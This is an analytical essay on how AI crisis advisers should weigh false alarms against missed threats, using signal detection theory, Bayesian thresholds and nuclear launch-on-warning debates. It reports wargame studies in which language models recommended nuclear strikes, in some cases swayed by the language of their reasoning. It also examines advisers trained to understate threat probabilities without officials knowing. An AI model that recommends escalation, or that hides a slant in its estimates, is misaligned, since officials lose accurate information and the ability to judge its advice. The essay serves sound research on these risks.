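# How AI advisers in security crises should weigh false alarms against missed threats

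## Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives officials assessments or recommendations in a crisis but does not itself act. It might sort radar tracks, summarise a night's intelligence reports, or estimate for a minister the chance that troops massing across a border are about to invade. It can raise a false alarm by reporting a threat that does not exist, or it can miss a real one. Better sensors and models make both errors rarer. With the sensors and models already in place, though, reducing false alarms means missing more threats, so somebody has to decide how many of each to accept. People who work on military AI disagree about where that decision should be made. Some would train the adviser itself to lean toward restraint. Others want it to supply accurate probabilities and let people judge how bad each error would be, and some fear that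 any lean would eventually hide a real attack.

### What AI advisers do now

The Pentagon's flagship AI platform is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many data feeds into one digital map. In May 2025 it reportedly had more than 20,000 users, including the Joint Staff, intelligence agencies and NATO allies (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Every US combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), which describes a policy memo meant to speed up "AI-enabled decision-making". The Pentagon's AI chief credits the platform with replacing "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

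In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit advertised a project more directly concerned with warning than Maven, which is a general tool with many other uses. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes software that would fuse video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified reports into "confidence-scored alerts" about missiles and threats in space. The alerts could go to an analyst or straight into automated workflows, and they should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two. The requirements that Peck lists include figures for speed and data volume, but for accuracy they specify only "significant" improvement over existing systems, with no stated balance between false alarms and misses.

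Nuclear warning has moved more slowly. Existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes software that might come next, which would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot a faulty sensor from odd patterns in its readings. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. However, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that for the Pentagon as a whole, nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and conventional operations. They note that the US military used AI for intelligence analysis and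 planning in its operations in Iran.

Governments have mostly responded to these worries by promising that humans will make the decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, which leaves Israel and North Korea. The promises differ in scope, as the statements in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* show. In May 2026 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control".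 Russia speaks of human judgement playing "a decisive role", and Pakistan supports the principle and urges others to endorse it.

In 2024, China joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, China's arms control white paper used the looser phrase "relevant weapons systems". Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, interprets this as a return to broader wording and a sign that China's position could still change.

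None of these states has agreed with the others on what the words mean, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major ones on putting them into practice. Under the definition that the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise its targets. An AI adviser leaves that requirement intact, but the operator then authorises targets using information that software has assembled. For this reason, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle necessary but "insufficient". *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, raises the same doubt about leaders who depend on AI-generated assessments. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that, at a minimum,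 leaders must know which assessments come from AI, be able to challenge their assumptions and confidence levels, and have the time and authority to disregard them. To challenge a confidence level, an official has to know what it measures and what to do with it.

### Signal and noise

Software such as Northrop Grumman's program can reduce the number of false missile tracks in two ways. It can get better at distinguishing missiles from clutter, or it can require stronger evidence before reporting anything, in which case it will also discard some real missiles. The operator sees fewer false tracks either way and can't tell which change caused the drop, at least until there is a real missile to detect.

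Signal detection theory separates them. Engineers worked out its mathematics for radar in the 1940s and 1950s, and psychologists borrowed it to study how people perceive faint lights and sounds. Suppose a warning system combines its sensor data into one number, the strength of the evidence for an attack. The number varies even when there is no attack, because sunlight glints off clouds and rockets launch satellites. In those conditions it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while during a real attack it varies around a mean of 2. The two curves overlap, so a reading of 1.5 might come from either. The designers have to choose a cut-off, or criterion, and have the system report an attack whenever the reading exceeds it.

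| Criterion | False alarms (share of quiet periods) | Hits (share of real attacks) | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |

The sensor is the same in every row. Moving the criterion from 2 to 3 cuts false alarms by a factor of about 17, but it also raises the share of attacks missed from half to five in six. A better sensor pushes the curves apart. If they stood four standard deviations apart instead of two, a criterion of 3 would still give false alarms in 0.1% of quiet periods, but it would catch 84% of attacks instead of 16%. The distance between the curves measures discrimination, which is how well a system distinguishes real threats from harmless events, regardless of its criterion.

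Statisticians often call the two errors Type I and Type II. Avoiding these labels is safer here because *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on nuclear warning systems, reverses the usual convention and uses Type I for missed signals and Type II for false alerts.

### Where the threshold should sit

The best criterion in the table depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often attacks happen, and a few lines of algebra show how.

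Let p be the probability that the threat is real, given everything known so far. Let C_F be the cost of taking some action when there is no threat, and C_M the cost of failing to take it when there is one. Both are extra costs, over and above what the right choice would have cost. Officials who act are wrong with probability 1 − p, so they expect to lose (1 − p) × C_F. Officials who hold off expect to lose p × C_M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

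p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of C_F to C_M. Anyone using the rule therefore has to say how many times worse one error is than the other, but doesn't have to put a price on a war. The threshold is 10/11, or 91%, if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed threat, 50% if the two are equally bad, and 1/11, or 9%, if a missed threat is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

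The same rule has a second form, which is handier when evidence comes in piece by piece. Dividing p by 1 − p gives the odds of a threat, and the rule becomes: act when the odds exceed C_F / C_M. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives the odds after new evidence as the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. Writing b for the base rate, the probability of a threat before the evidence arrived, officials should act when

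likelihood ratio > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − b) / b.

An alarm therefore needs stronger evidence when a false alarm would do more harm or when the threat is rarer. In the bell-curve example, the likelihood ratio is 1 at a reading of 1, about 7 at 2 and about 55 at 3. A criterion of 3 would therefore suit someone who thought the two errors were equally bad and the chance of attack was about 1 in 56.

Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, apply this test to attack warning, measuring harm in deaths. They take their base rate from records of wars between 1816 and 2007, which give roughly a 9% chance per year that somebody attacks a NATO member. They consider a false-alarm rate of 0.1% already hard to achieve, and even with perfect detection it yields a likelihood ratio of only 1,000. They conclude that no achievable sensor could justify launch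 on warning (firing on sensor evidence, before any warhead has landed) if the retaliation could grow to any scale. They find that a likelihood ratio of about 6 can be enough where satellites can confirm that the attack is limited, for example to ten missiles.

The first conclusion looks stronger than the second. Nine percent is the yearly rate for attacks of every size, most of them with conventional weapons, but a duty officer responding to an alert needs to know the chance of a missile attack in the next few minutes. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, which is probably still too high, the required likelihood ratio rises from 6 to about 6,000, well above what Standley and colleagues think a sensor can deliver.

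### One alert when attacks are rare

When the base rate of attacks is low, even an accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a single sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods, and 1 period in 10,000 contains an attack. Out of a million periods, 100 would contain an attack, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms in the 999,900 quiet periods. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alerts would be real, so the probability of an attack after one alert is about 9%.

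The alert still raises the probability of an attack about nine hundredfold, and silence from the sensor would have lowered it to about one in a million. But ten in eleven alerts are false, even though most people would describe the sensor as at least 99% accurate. A score of 99% on one of the confidence-scored alerts that the Pentagon wants to buy could mean that the system catches 99% of attacks, or that this particular alert is 99% likely to be real. In the example, the first figure is 99% and the second is 9%, so an official who confused them would badly misjudge the chance of an attack.

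The same alert supports a different conclusion when the base rate changes. In a severe crisis, if the probability of attack is 1 in 100 before the alert, one alert raises it to 91%. In quiet times, when one alert raises the probability only to 9%, a second alert from an equally reliable sensor that fails independently of the first would raise it to 99%. If the same glint of sunlight can set off both sensors, the second alert may barely raise the probability.

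The base rate is the weak point because nobody has a run of nuclear attacks from which to estimate it. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats probability as a degree of belief for this reason, and warns that with so little evidence the figures may be "fuzzy". If the true base rate might be ten times lower or higher than 1 in 10,000, the probability of an attack after one alert might be anything from 1% to 50%. An AI adviser that reports only 9% has chosen a base rate for the official, who can't question that choice unless the adviser shows it.

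### Discrimination, calibration and threshold

An adviser needs both discrimination and calibration, and the word "accuracy" is too loose to separate them. Discrimination is the distance between the bell curves. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 10% happen about 10% of the time. A system can have either without the other. In the example above, a system that gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 every day, whether or not there was an alert, would be perfectly calibrated but useless. One that gave 60% to every real attack and 40% to every harmless event would discriminate perfectly, yet an official waiting for 91% would never act on it. Poor calibration is easier to repair, since anyone with enough past cases can relabel the 60% as 100% and the 40% as 0%, while relabelling cannot help a system that fails to distinguish missiles from clouds.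 Rare events do not supply enough past cases, however, which makes calibration hard even to measure for them.

The threshold is based on the harm an action could do, which depends on what a country has to lose and what its leaders value, so more data about missiles will not settle where it should be.

In practice, the threshold and the estimate are easy to mix up. Suppose an official has decided to raise the alert level whenever the odds of attack pass 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%, but the adviser's developers, wary of false alarms, have trained it to understate the odds by a factor of five. After one alert in quiet times, it gives 2% instead of 9%, so the official does nothing. The alert level will now go up only when the true probability reaches 20%, about four times the threshold the official chose, and the official has no way of knowing this.

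### One estimate, several actions

So far the choice has been between acting and not acting, but a government that receives a warning can check again, raise the alert level, disperse its forces so that they are harder to hit, or strike. The probability of attack is the same for all of these actions, but the harm from a mistake differs enormously, so each has its own threshold. The harm ratios below are invented for illustration and don't come from any state's doctrine.

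| Action | Cost ratio | Threshold | One alert in quiet times (9%) | One alert in a severe crisis (91%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check with another sensor | 1/1,000 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Raise the alert level | 1/20 | 4.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Disperse forces | 1/4 | 20% | No | Yes |
| Strike | 1,000 | 99.9% | No | No |

A single alert in quiet times is thus enough reason to look harder and wake people up, but not nearly enough to shoot. Military organisations already set different warning standards for different purposes. The arithmetic also shows how much a sensor's value depends on the action it informs. The mediocre sensor from the first table has curves two standard deviations apart. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the best criterion for an action whose two errors are equally harmful is 5.6, at which the sensor would catch about one attack in 6,000, making it practically useless for that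 action. For a check that, if needless, does a thousandth as much harm as a missed attack, the best criterion is about 2.2, and the same sensor catches 44% of attacks with false alarms in under 2% of quiet periods.

When the choice is whether to strike on warning, C_M should include only the damage that a prompt strike would have prevented, which may be a small part of the damage the attack does. A country with submarines that can retaliate next week loses little by waiting, so its C_M for an immediate strike is small and its threshold is close to 100%. A country whose only missiles sit in silos that the incoming warheads may destroy may have a larger C_M and therefore a lower threshold. An adviser with the same estimate of the probability of attack could properly support different choices in the two countries.

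C_F is also hard to pin down, because the opponent may react to a false alarm. Standley and colleagues discuss bombers that can take off on warning and turn back if the alarm proves false, but they point out that launching the bombers by mistake could force the enemy to decide whether to launch on warning too. Dispersing forces carries some of the same risk. The rule assumes that the official's action doesn't change the probability of attack, which is only roughly true in a tense standoff. An action that frightens the opponent raises the chance of the attack it was meant to guard against, and the cost ratio has to include that added risk.

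### Two meanings of "conservative"

Most people would like an AI adviser in a crisis to be conservative, but they may mean opposite things by the word. To a safety engineer, a conservative system assumes the worst. A conservative adviser would therefore warn early and accept many false alarms, like a smoke detector that goes off at burnt toast. To a lawyer or a diplomat, being conservative means holding back from a grave step until the evidence is overwhelming. Researchers in signal detection theory use the word much as the lawyer does, for a high criterion that yields few reports.

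From here on, "conservative" has the second meaning, a high threshold for forceful steps. An adviser can also have a low threshold for reporting, meaning that it reports possible threats on thin evidence. One system can have both thresholds, as the table of actions suggests, by flagging a 2% chance of attack to the duty officer while recommending only another look.

The phrase "restraint lean" covers two separate designs: deliberately tilting an adviser toward doubting threats, and tilting it toward recommending less forceful action. A tilt toward doubt lowers the probability reported to officials, which affects every decision they base on it, including whether to check again. A tilt in the recommendations can raise the threshold for a strike without changing the reported probability or the threshold for a phone call.

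## The case for an adviser that leans toward restraint

A strike is the only one of the four actions in the last table that nobody can undo. Officials can lower a raised alert the next morning and bring dispersed forces home. An official who holds fire during a real attack may still be able to retaliate an hour later, but one who fires on a false alarm has started a nuclear war. People who want to build restraint into AI advisers cite this difference, and they add that fear and haste push officials toward striking.

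### Acting now or waiting for one more signal

Economists have studied the same choice in business investment. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, asked when a firm should buy equipment that it can't convert to another use, given that it will soon know more. He concluded that the firm should buy now only if the cost of waiting exceeds the probability that the next news will show the purchase to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

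The rule carries over to a strike on warning. Keep p, C_F and C_M from before, and suppose that a second sensor will report in a few minutes. It confirms a real attack with probability h and wrongly confirms a false alarm with probability f. Let D be the part of C_M that a country loses by striking after this report instead of before it. An official who strikes now expects to lose (1 − p) × C_F. One who waits, and strikes only on confirmation, still loses C_F if the second sensor errs too. In a real attack the one who waits loses D if the sensor confirms it and the whole of C_M if it doesn't. Waiting is cheaper when

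(1 − p) × (1 − f) × C_F > p × [h × D + (1 − h) × C_M].

The left side is the expected harm from mistaken strikes that waiting would prevent, and the right side is the price of the delay.

After the alert in a severe crisis, the probability of attack was 91%. Under the simple rule, an official who thinks a mistaken strike and a missed attack are equally bad should strike at once. But if the official can wait for a second sensor that is just as reliable and fails independently, striking at once is right only if the delay would forfeit more than about 9% of C_M. If a mistaken strike is five times as bad as a missed attack, that figure rises to 49%.

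Bernanke also showed that only bad news, meaning news that counts against acting, gives a reason to wait. Someone about to strike will not act differently on learning that the attack is even more certain, so waiting another ten minutes is valuable only because the alert may prove false in that time. More doubt makes waiting more valuable if the doubt will soon shrink. A few minutes of radar data can settle whether there are objects in the sky but not the base rate of nuclear attack, so uncertainty about the base rate is not in itself a reason to wait.

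Waiting is the wrong choice when D is close to C_M because the forces would not survive the delay. It is also wrong when the evidence would come too late to use. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an analyst who must repeatedly choose between alerting a superior and waiting for another signal, and it counts an alert that leaves too little time for a response as a missed one. Waiting for a second sensor is also pointless if the same glint of sunlight would fool it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on irreversible decisions in environmental policy, makes the point that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance. It adds that delay can itself do irreversible harm in climate policy. The same is true for a country whose missiles may be destroyed within the hour.

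American analysts disagree about how large D is for the United States. *Launch Under Attack* (2023), published in War on the Rocks, suggests that it is small. Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 US missile silos. Even assuming that every Russian missile worked perfectly, between 102 and 205 US missiles survived on average, in addition to about 1,000 warheads on submarines. About 300 of the 400 missiles would have been needed to hit Russian silos and bases, but these would hardly be worth hitting after an all-out attack, so even 102 missiles could hit most of the remaining targets. Launching early also would not reduce the number of warheads that landed on the United States.

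In *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a reply published in War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Derek Williams argue that giving up the option to launch before incoming missiles land would be dangerous. If US missiles were off alert, they say, Russia could fire, inspect the damage by satellite, and fire again at what was left. Cruise missiles could destroy submarines in port and bombers on the ground, and blind the command system. They also argue that the option deters an attack because Moscow might end up hitting empty silos. The danger of repeated strikes is a reason against taking missiles off alert, which Lowther and Williams consider the only convincing way to give up the option. It is a weaker reason against keeping the missiles ready and waiting for proof, since the president could fire the surviving missiles before a second wave. Damage to the command system is a harder problem,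 because then nobody may be able to give the order.

China may expect to lose more by waiting. The Pentagon's report on Chinese forces, quoted in Erickson (2025), describes satellites that can detect a launch within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, which might allow a counterstrike before the first warhead lands.

### An order that the president can cancel

A government can also change its procedures to make waiting less risky. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes one such change. Winnefeld, a retired admiral, once commanded NORAD, the US-Canadian organisation that watches for missile attacks. He worries that a president in doubt will see only two choices, launching at once or doing nothing, and that either could be a disaster. He proposes a third option, "decide under attack", in which the president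 could order submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles to retaliate a few hours later. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but it would stand if the attack was real and the president died.

In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) argue that instead of launching under attack, the United States should wait to retaliate until it has better evidence, such as agreement among more sensors or a confirmed impact. Machine learning is one of their reasons. Operators who used to check raw sensor data may in future see only a program's verdict. The program's designers would have few real launches to train it on, so they would also rely on simulations, which depend on intelligence about enemy missiles. A program fitted too closely to known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Because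 attacks almost never happen, the program would also be right almost every day by reporting none, and its operators might come to trust it too much. Hackers could hide real missiles from it or insert fake ones.

The delayed order lowers D in the inequality, because retaliation no longer depends on the president's survival. It also makes responding to a false alarm far less harmful, as long as someone cancels in time. But if communications fail, the strike goes ahead. Winnefeld considers it extremely unlikely that a false warning, a launch order and the loss of the command system or the president would all happen together. That is reasonable if the causes are independent, but Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could fake a warning across several systems and then disrupt communications. They expect other channels to survive, since no warheads would have landed.

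An adviser can lean toward restraint without biasing its estimates. The software could report 9% or 91%, whichever the evidence supported, because the restraint would be built into the procedure.

### Sankaran's false-alarm adviser

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that no attack was under way once satellites and radars had raised an alert. It would check the alert "from other diverse perspectives" as well as the technical one, and present officials with the case for restraint. He observes that in past alarms it was people who doubted the machines. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning partly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Sankaran would train the algorithm on earlier false alerts and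 warning failures, so that it had benchmarks for testing a new alert quickly. He also wants it to reassure officials, who would have better grounds for acting if they had seen the best case against an attack and found it weak.

Sankaran doesn't specify the checks, but past failures suggest some. The program could look for a training exercise running on the live system, compare the warning display with the raw data, and assess whether the apparent raid is large enough to make military sense.

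Learning such checks from history would be difficult. The known false alarms are few and had different causes, such as a training tape, a failed chip and sunlight on clouds. Engineers tend to fix each cause afterwards, so the next alarm will probably have a new one. The record also contains no real nuclear missile attack, so a program could score 100% by calling every alert false. A perfect score on so few cases would prove little anyway, since even if a quarter of such alarms were real, ten in a row would all be false about 6% of the time. Data from other kinds of crisis may not help much. Messmer (2025) warns in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that a system trained on such data could miss or misread the signals of a nuclear crisis.

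A more promising design would use a written list of checks and reserve machine learning for problems with plenty of examples, such as recognising a failing sensor or a satellite launch. It could not discover an unfamiliar cause by itself, but officials would know what it had checked.

### If the machine always says "false alarm"

An adviser built to argue that an alarm is false can still inform an official through the evidence it presents. Its verdict alone carries no information, because it is the same whether or not missiles are coming. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the official's odds should not move. But the official can learn from the strength of the adviser's case, just as jurors learn a good deal from whether a defence lawyer has an alibi to offer, even though the lawyer always asks for an acquittal.

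As an invented example, suppose the challenger finds a specific fault behind 80% of false alerts and, by coincidence, during 5% of real attacks. Finding a fault then divides the odds of attack by 16. Finding none multiplies them by 4.75, so a failed search for an innocent explanation is evidence of an attack. After one alert in quiet times, the probability of attack would go from 9% to 0.6% if the challenger found a fault and to 32% if it didn't. In the severe crisis, it would go from 91% to 38% if the challenger found a fault and to 98% if it didn't.

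Blum and Paté-Cornell apply similar reasoning to Pearl Harbor. After 26 November 1941, US listeners intercepted no radio signals that they attributed to the Japanese carriers, and some analysts reported no sign that the fleet had left home waters. But US officers had expected a force attacking Hawaii to hide its approach, and ships in the Japanese-held Mandate islands to produce heavy radio traffic. The silence should therefore have raised the probability of an attack on Hawaii.

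This answer to the objection holds only if the challenger can report that it found no fault and officials know how often it does so. A language model can always write a plausible case that an alarm is false, so a well-written case would give officials very little evidence. The useful output is a fault that somebody can check, or a statement that the challenger found none.

### Instructing language models to de-escalate

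Recent proposals mostly concern general-purpose language models. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that officials will use these models despite the warnings, and that simple instructions can control the escalation seen in earlier wargames. They had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. When they told it to write private notes on de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear attacks disappeared. Notes on balancing objectives against risk cut the score by 28%, and a short summary of research on escalation cut it by 8%.

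That is a large effect for fewer than 50 added words, although it comes from one model and ten runs per condition. A bigger limitation, which Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, is that the game doesn't measure whether nations achieved their objectives, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. The experiment shows that an instruction can reduce forceful action, but not how many necessary responses it prevents along with the reckless ones.

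Others would change how models are trained. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that the most escalatory of five models in an earlier wargame was the only one not trained on human feedback, and treats this as an argument for such techniques. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks also says laboratories could fine-tune models to make better strategic decisions, but calls it plausible that training on human feedback causes escalation. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* suggests that careful instruction and fine-tuning could reduce a bias toward escalation. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* (2026) calls for tests before deployment, because an adviser can shape which responses officials regard as acceptable.

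Most of these proposals would remove a tilt toward escalation, which demands less than adding a tilt toward restraint. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* offers a reason to go further. In the crises of 1962 and 1983, people showed more restraint than the doctrine of the day called for, and a system trained on that doctrine might have launched nuclear weapons. An adviser that perfectly reproduced official thinking would then lack the restraint those people showed. Brookings also cautions against assuming that people will always show it.

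### A lean that the user cannot see

Officials can discount a challenger that openly argues one side, and they can ask another adviser for the opposite case, but they can't do either with a general adviser whose lean they don't know about. If they knew how far it understated the odds of attack, they could correct for that. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model assumes that the analyst weighs false alarms against missed threats as the decision-maker does. If the developers have built their own caution into the adviser, an official who then applies a high threshold counts the harm of a false alarm twice.

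Some AI advisers' leanings are already hard to see. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to advise a nuclear-armed nation that was already winning a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Given the same English description of the game, the model chose to launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Someone who saw only the recommendation could not tell that the language of the reasoning mattered. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models multiple-choice crisis scenarios. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, and seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea.

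A supporter of restraint could reply that every available model has some lean, so it is better to choose the lean than to get one by accident. That seems right, but it is also a reason to measure the lean and tell officials about it, which would make the adviser more like Sankaran's challenger.

The value of waiting is a reason for an adviser to be cautious about recommending irreversible acts, but not to understate the probability of attack. Waiting helps only if officials use the time well. Steps such as raising the alert level and dispersing forces help a country survive a delay, so waiting becomes more dangerous if officials skip them because of an adviser's low estimates.

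## The case for unslanted estimates that leave the costs to people

Officials are less likely to skip precautions if nobody has pushed the threat estimate down. On this view, an adviser should estimate the probability of a threat as accurately as it can and let officials decide how bad a false alarm or a missed threat would be. Human intelligence analysts already work under a similar rule, at least officially. Blum and Paté-Cornell note that analysts "are not supposed to express their own preferences".

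One argument for the rule is accountability. How many needless alerts a country should accept to avoid one missed attack is a political question, and a minister who gets it wrong can lose office. An engineer who settles it by choosing a number in a training script answers to nobody outside the company, and the minister may never learn of the number. Another argument is mathematical. Every official can use the same honest estimate for any action, whereas a slanted estimate suits only one weighting of false alarms against missed attacks.

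### What a training weight does to a probability

Developers usually train a classifier by penalising it on past cases, and the penalty grows as the probability it gave to the true answer shrinks. The commonest penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. To make the system warier of false alarms, they can multiply the penalty by a weight w, smaller than 1, whenever the threat was real, so that misses count for less. Suppose that among cases that look alike to the system, a share p were real threats, and that the system reports a probability q for all of them. Its average penalty is

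−w × p × log q − (1 − p) × log(1 − q).

This is smallest when w × p / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q), and solving for q gives

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If w is 1, the system does best by reporting the true frequency, p. If w is 0.1 and p is 30%, it does best by reporting 0.03/0.73, or 4%. The formula is easier to remember in odds, because the reported odds are the true odds times w. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version for any number of categories.

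The weight does have a legitimate use if the system only ever answers yes or no about one action, and w matches how bad a missed threat is relative to a false alarm. A reported probability above 50% now means that the true one is above 1/(1 + w). For w = 0.1 that is 91%, which is the right threshold for someone who thinks a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed threat.

The trouble starts when an official reads the number as a probability. Suppose the official also thinks a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed threat, doesn't know that the developers have already built that weight into the number, and waits for the adviser to report 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. The true odds are then 100 to 1, because the official and the developers have each applied the factor of ten. The official therefore acts only when the true probability reaches 99%, which would be correct for someone who thought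 a false alarm a hundred times as bad.

The same weight distorts the thresholds for the four actions discussed earlier, with their invented cost ratios.

| Action | Threshold the official chose | True probability at which the official acts, if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Check with another sensor | 0.1% | 1% |
| Raise the alert level | 4.8% | 33% |
| Disperse forces | 20% | 71% |
| Strike | 99.9% | 99.99% |

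A 30% chance of a threat is reason enough for an official to raise the alert level and disperse forces. If the adviser slants that estimate down to 4%, the official only checks again. Slanting the estimate also means a strike requires evidence ten times stronger, but the official's own threshold for striking was already higher than a single alert could reach, even in a severe crisis. The slant therefore prevents useful precautions while adding caution about strikes, which the official already had plenty of.

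### Undoing the shift

Anyone who knows w can reverse the distortion by dividing the reported odds by it. In terms of probabilities,

p = q / (q + w(1 − q)),

which turns the 4% back into 30%, give or take the rounding. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, recovered probabilities from a weighted algorithm with a correction based on a model of how it learns, and tested the method on software that detects pneumonia in X-rays.

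In a crisis the correction would be less reliable than the algebra suggests. If the adviser rounds to whole percentages, a report of 1% could correspond to an unslanted estimate anywhere from about 5% to 13%. If it writes "unlikely", there is no number to correct. The formula also needs a single weight that applies to every case. Developers who teach a language model caution by rewarding cautious answers may end up with one that plays down some kinds of threat far more than others, which no single value of w can correct.

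It is awkward to defend a slanted estimate by saying that officials can undo the slant. Those who undo it end up with the unslanted estimate, so the slant can restrain only officials who don't know that it exists or how large it is.

### Bringing in the costs after training

Since around 2000, computer scientists have studied how best to account for the costs of errors, under the name cost-sensitive learning. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) describes methods that do this before, during or after training. Developers can change the mix of training cases, build the costs into the training penalty, or train the model normally and then adjust its probabilities or move the threshold. Moving the threshold lets an official change the cost ratio during a crisis without waiting for anyone to retrain the model.

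Autor and colleagues tested whether a system learns better when its training reflects what its users care about. They used networks that read chest X-rays and networks that classify photographs. In each test they treated one category, such as pneumonia, as 99 times as important as any other. They trained some networks with that weight and some without it, adjusted the unweighted networks' outputs afterwards using the formula above, and scored both kinds by the weighted penalty.

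The unweighted networks did better even by that measure. Over five runs, their average penalty was 7% lower for pneumonia, between 1% and 6% lower for three other chest conditions, 27% lower for photographs of cats and 15% lower for maple trees. The resulting classifications improved less, by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for two of the other conditions.

Autor and colleagues blame the way a heavy weight compresses the scores. With a weight of 99, the network reports a 30% chance of pneumonia as 98% and a 60% chance as 99%. Its penalty is almost the same whether or not it distinguishes those patients, so it learns little about the difference during training. A restraint weight of 0.1 compresses the scores less, turning 30% and 60% into 4% and 13%.

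This is good evidence that nobody needs to put the costs into training, but weaker evidence that doing so would harm a military adviser. The experiments used a much larger weight, and they raised the importance of the dangerous category, whereas a lean towards restraint would lower it. Autor and colleagues also report that earlier work had mostly found, or guessed, that it makes little difference at which stage the costs come in. One of their side results deserves more attention from people who favour unslanted estimates, because leaving the costs to people works only if people supply them. Unweighted networks whose outputs nobody adjusted did significantly worse than weighted ones.

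### An analyst who must decide when to warn

Somebody also has to decide when an estimate is worth a call to the minister, and that decision requires weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed threat. Blum and Paté-Cornell model this decision. Their analyst begins with probabilities for what the adversary intends and can do. As each signal arrives, she updates her beliefs about how far the preparations have gone, allowing for sources that may be unreliable. She then projects the crisis forward to find the probability of an attack in each coming period, and compares the expected loss from alerting her superior now with the expected loss from alerting at each later time. If alerting now has the lowest expected loss, she gives the alert. Otherwise, she waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

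The last step requires the analyst to know both how her superior weighs a needless alert against a missed attack and how long the response takes, and no sensor can supply either.

For Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell put their imaginary analyst in the US Navy's War Plans Division on 27 November 1941. They divided the Pacific into triangles, tracked the possible positions of the Japanese carriers every twelve hours, and considered six targets. From the reports of the time, they inferred an 85.5% probability that the carriers would attack Manila Bay and a 9.5% probability that they would attack Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies. Each further half-day of radio silence shifted a little probability toward Oahu. On 6 December, the model's probability of an attack there within seven days was still only 2.5%.

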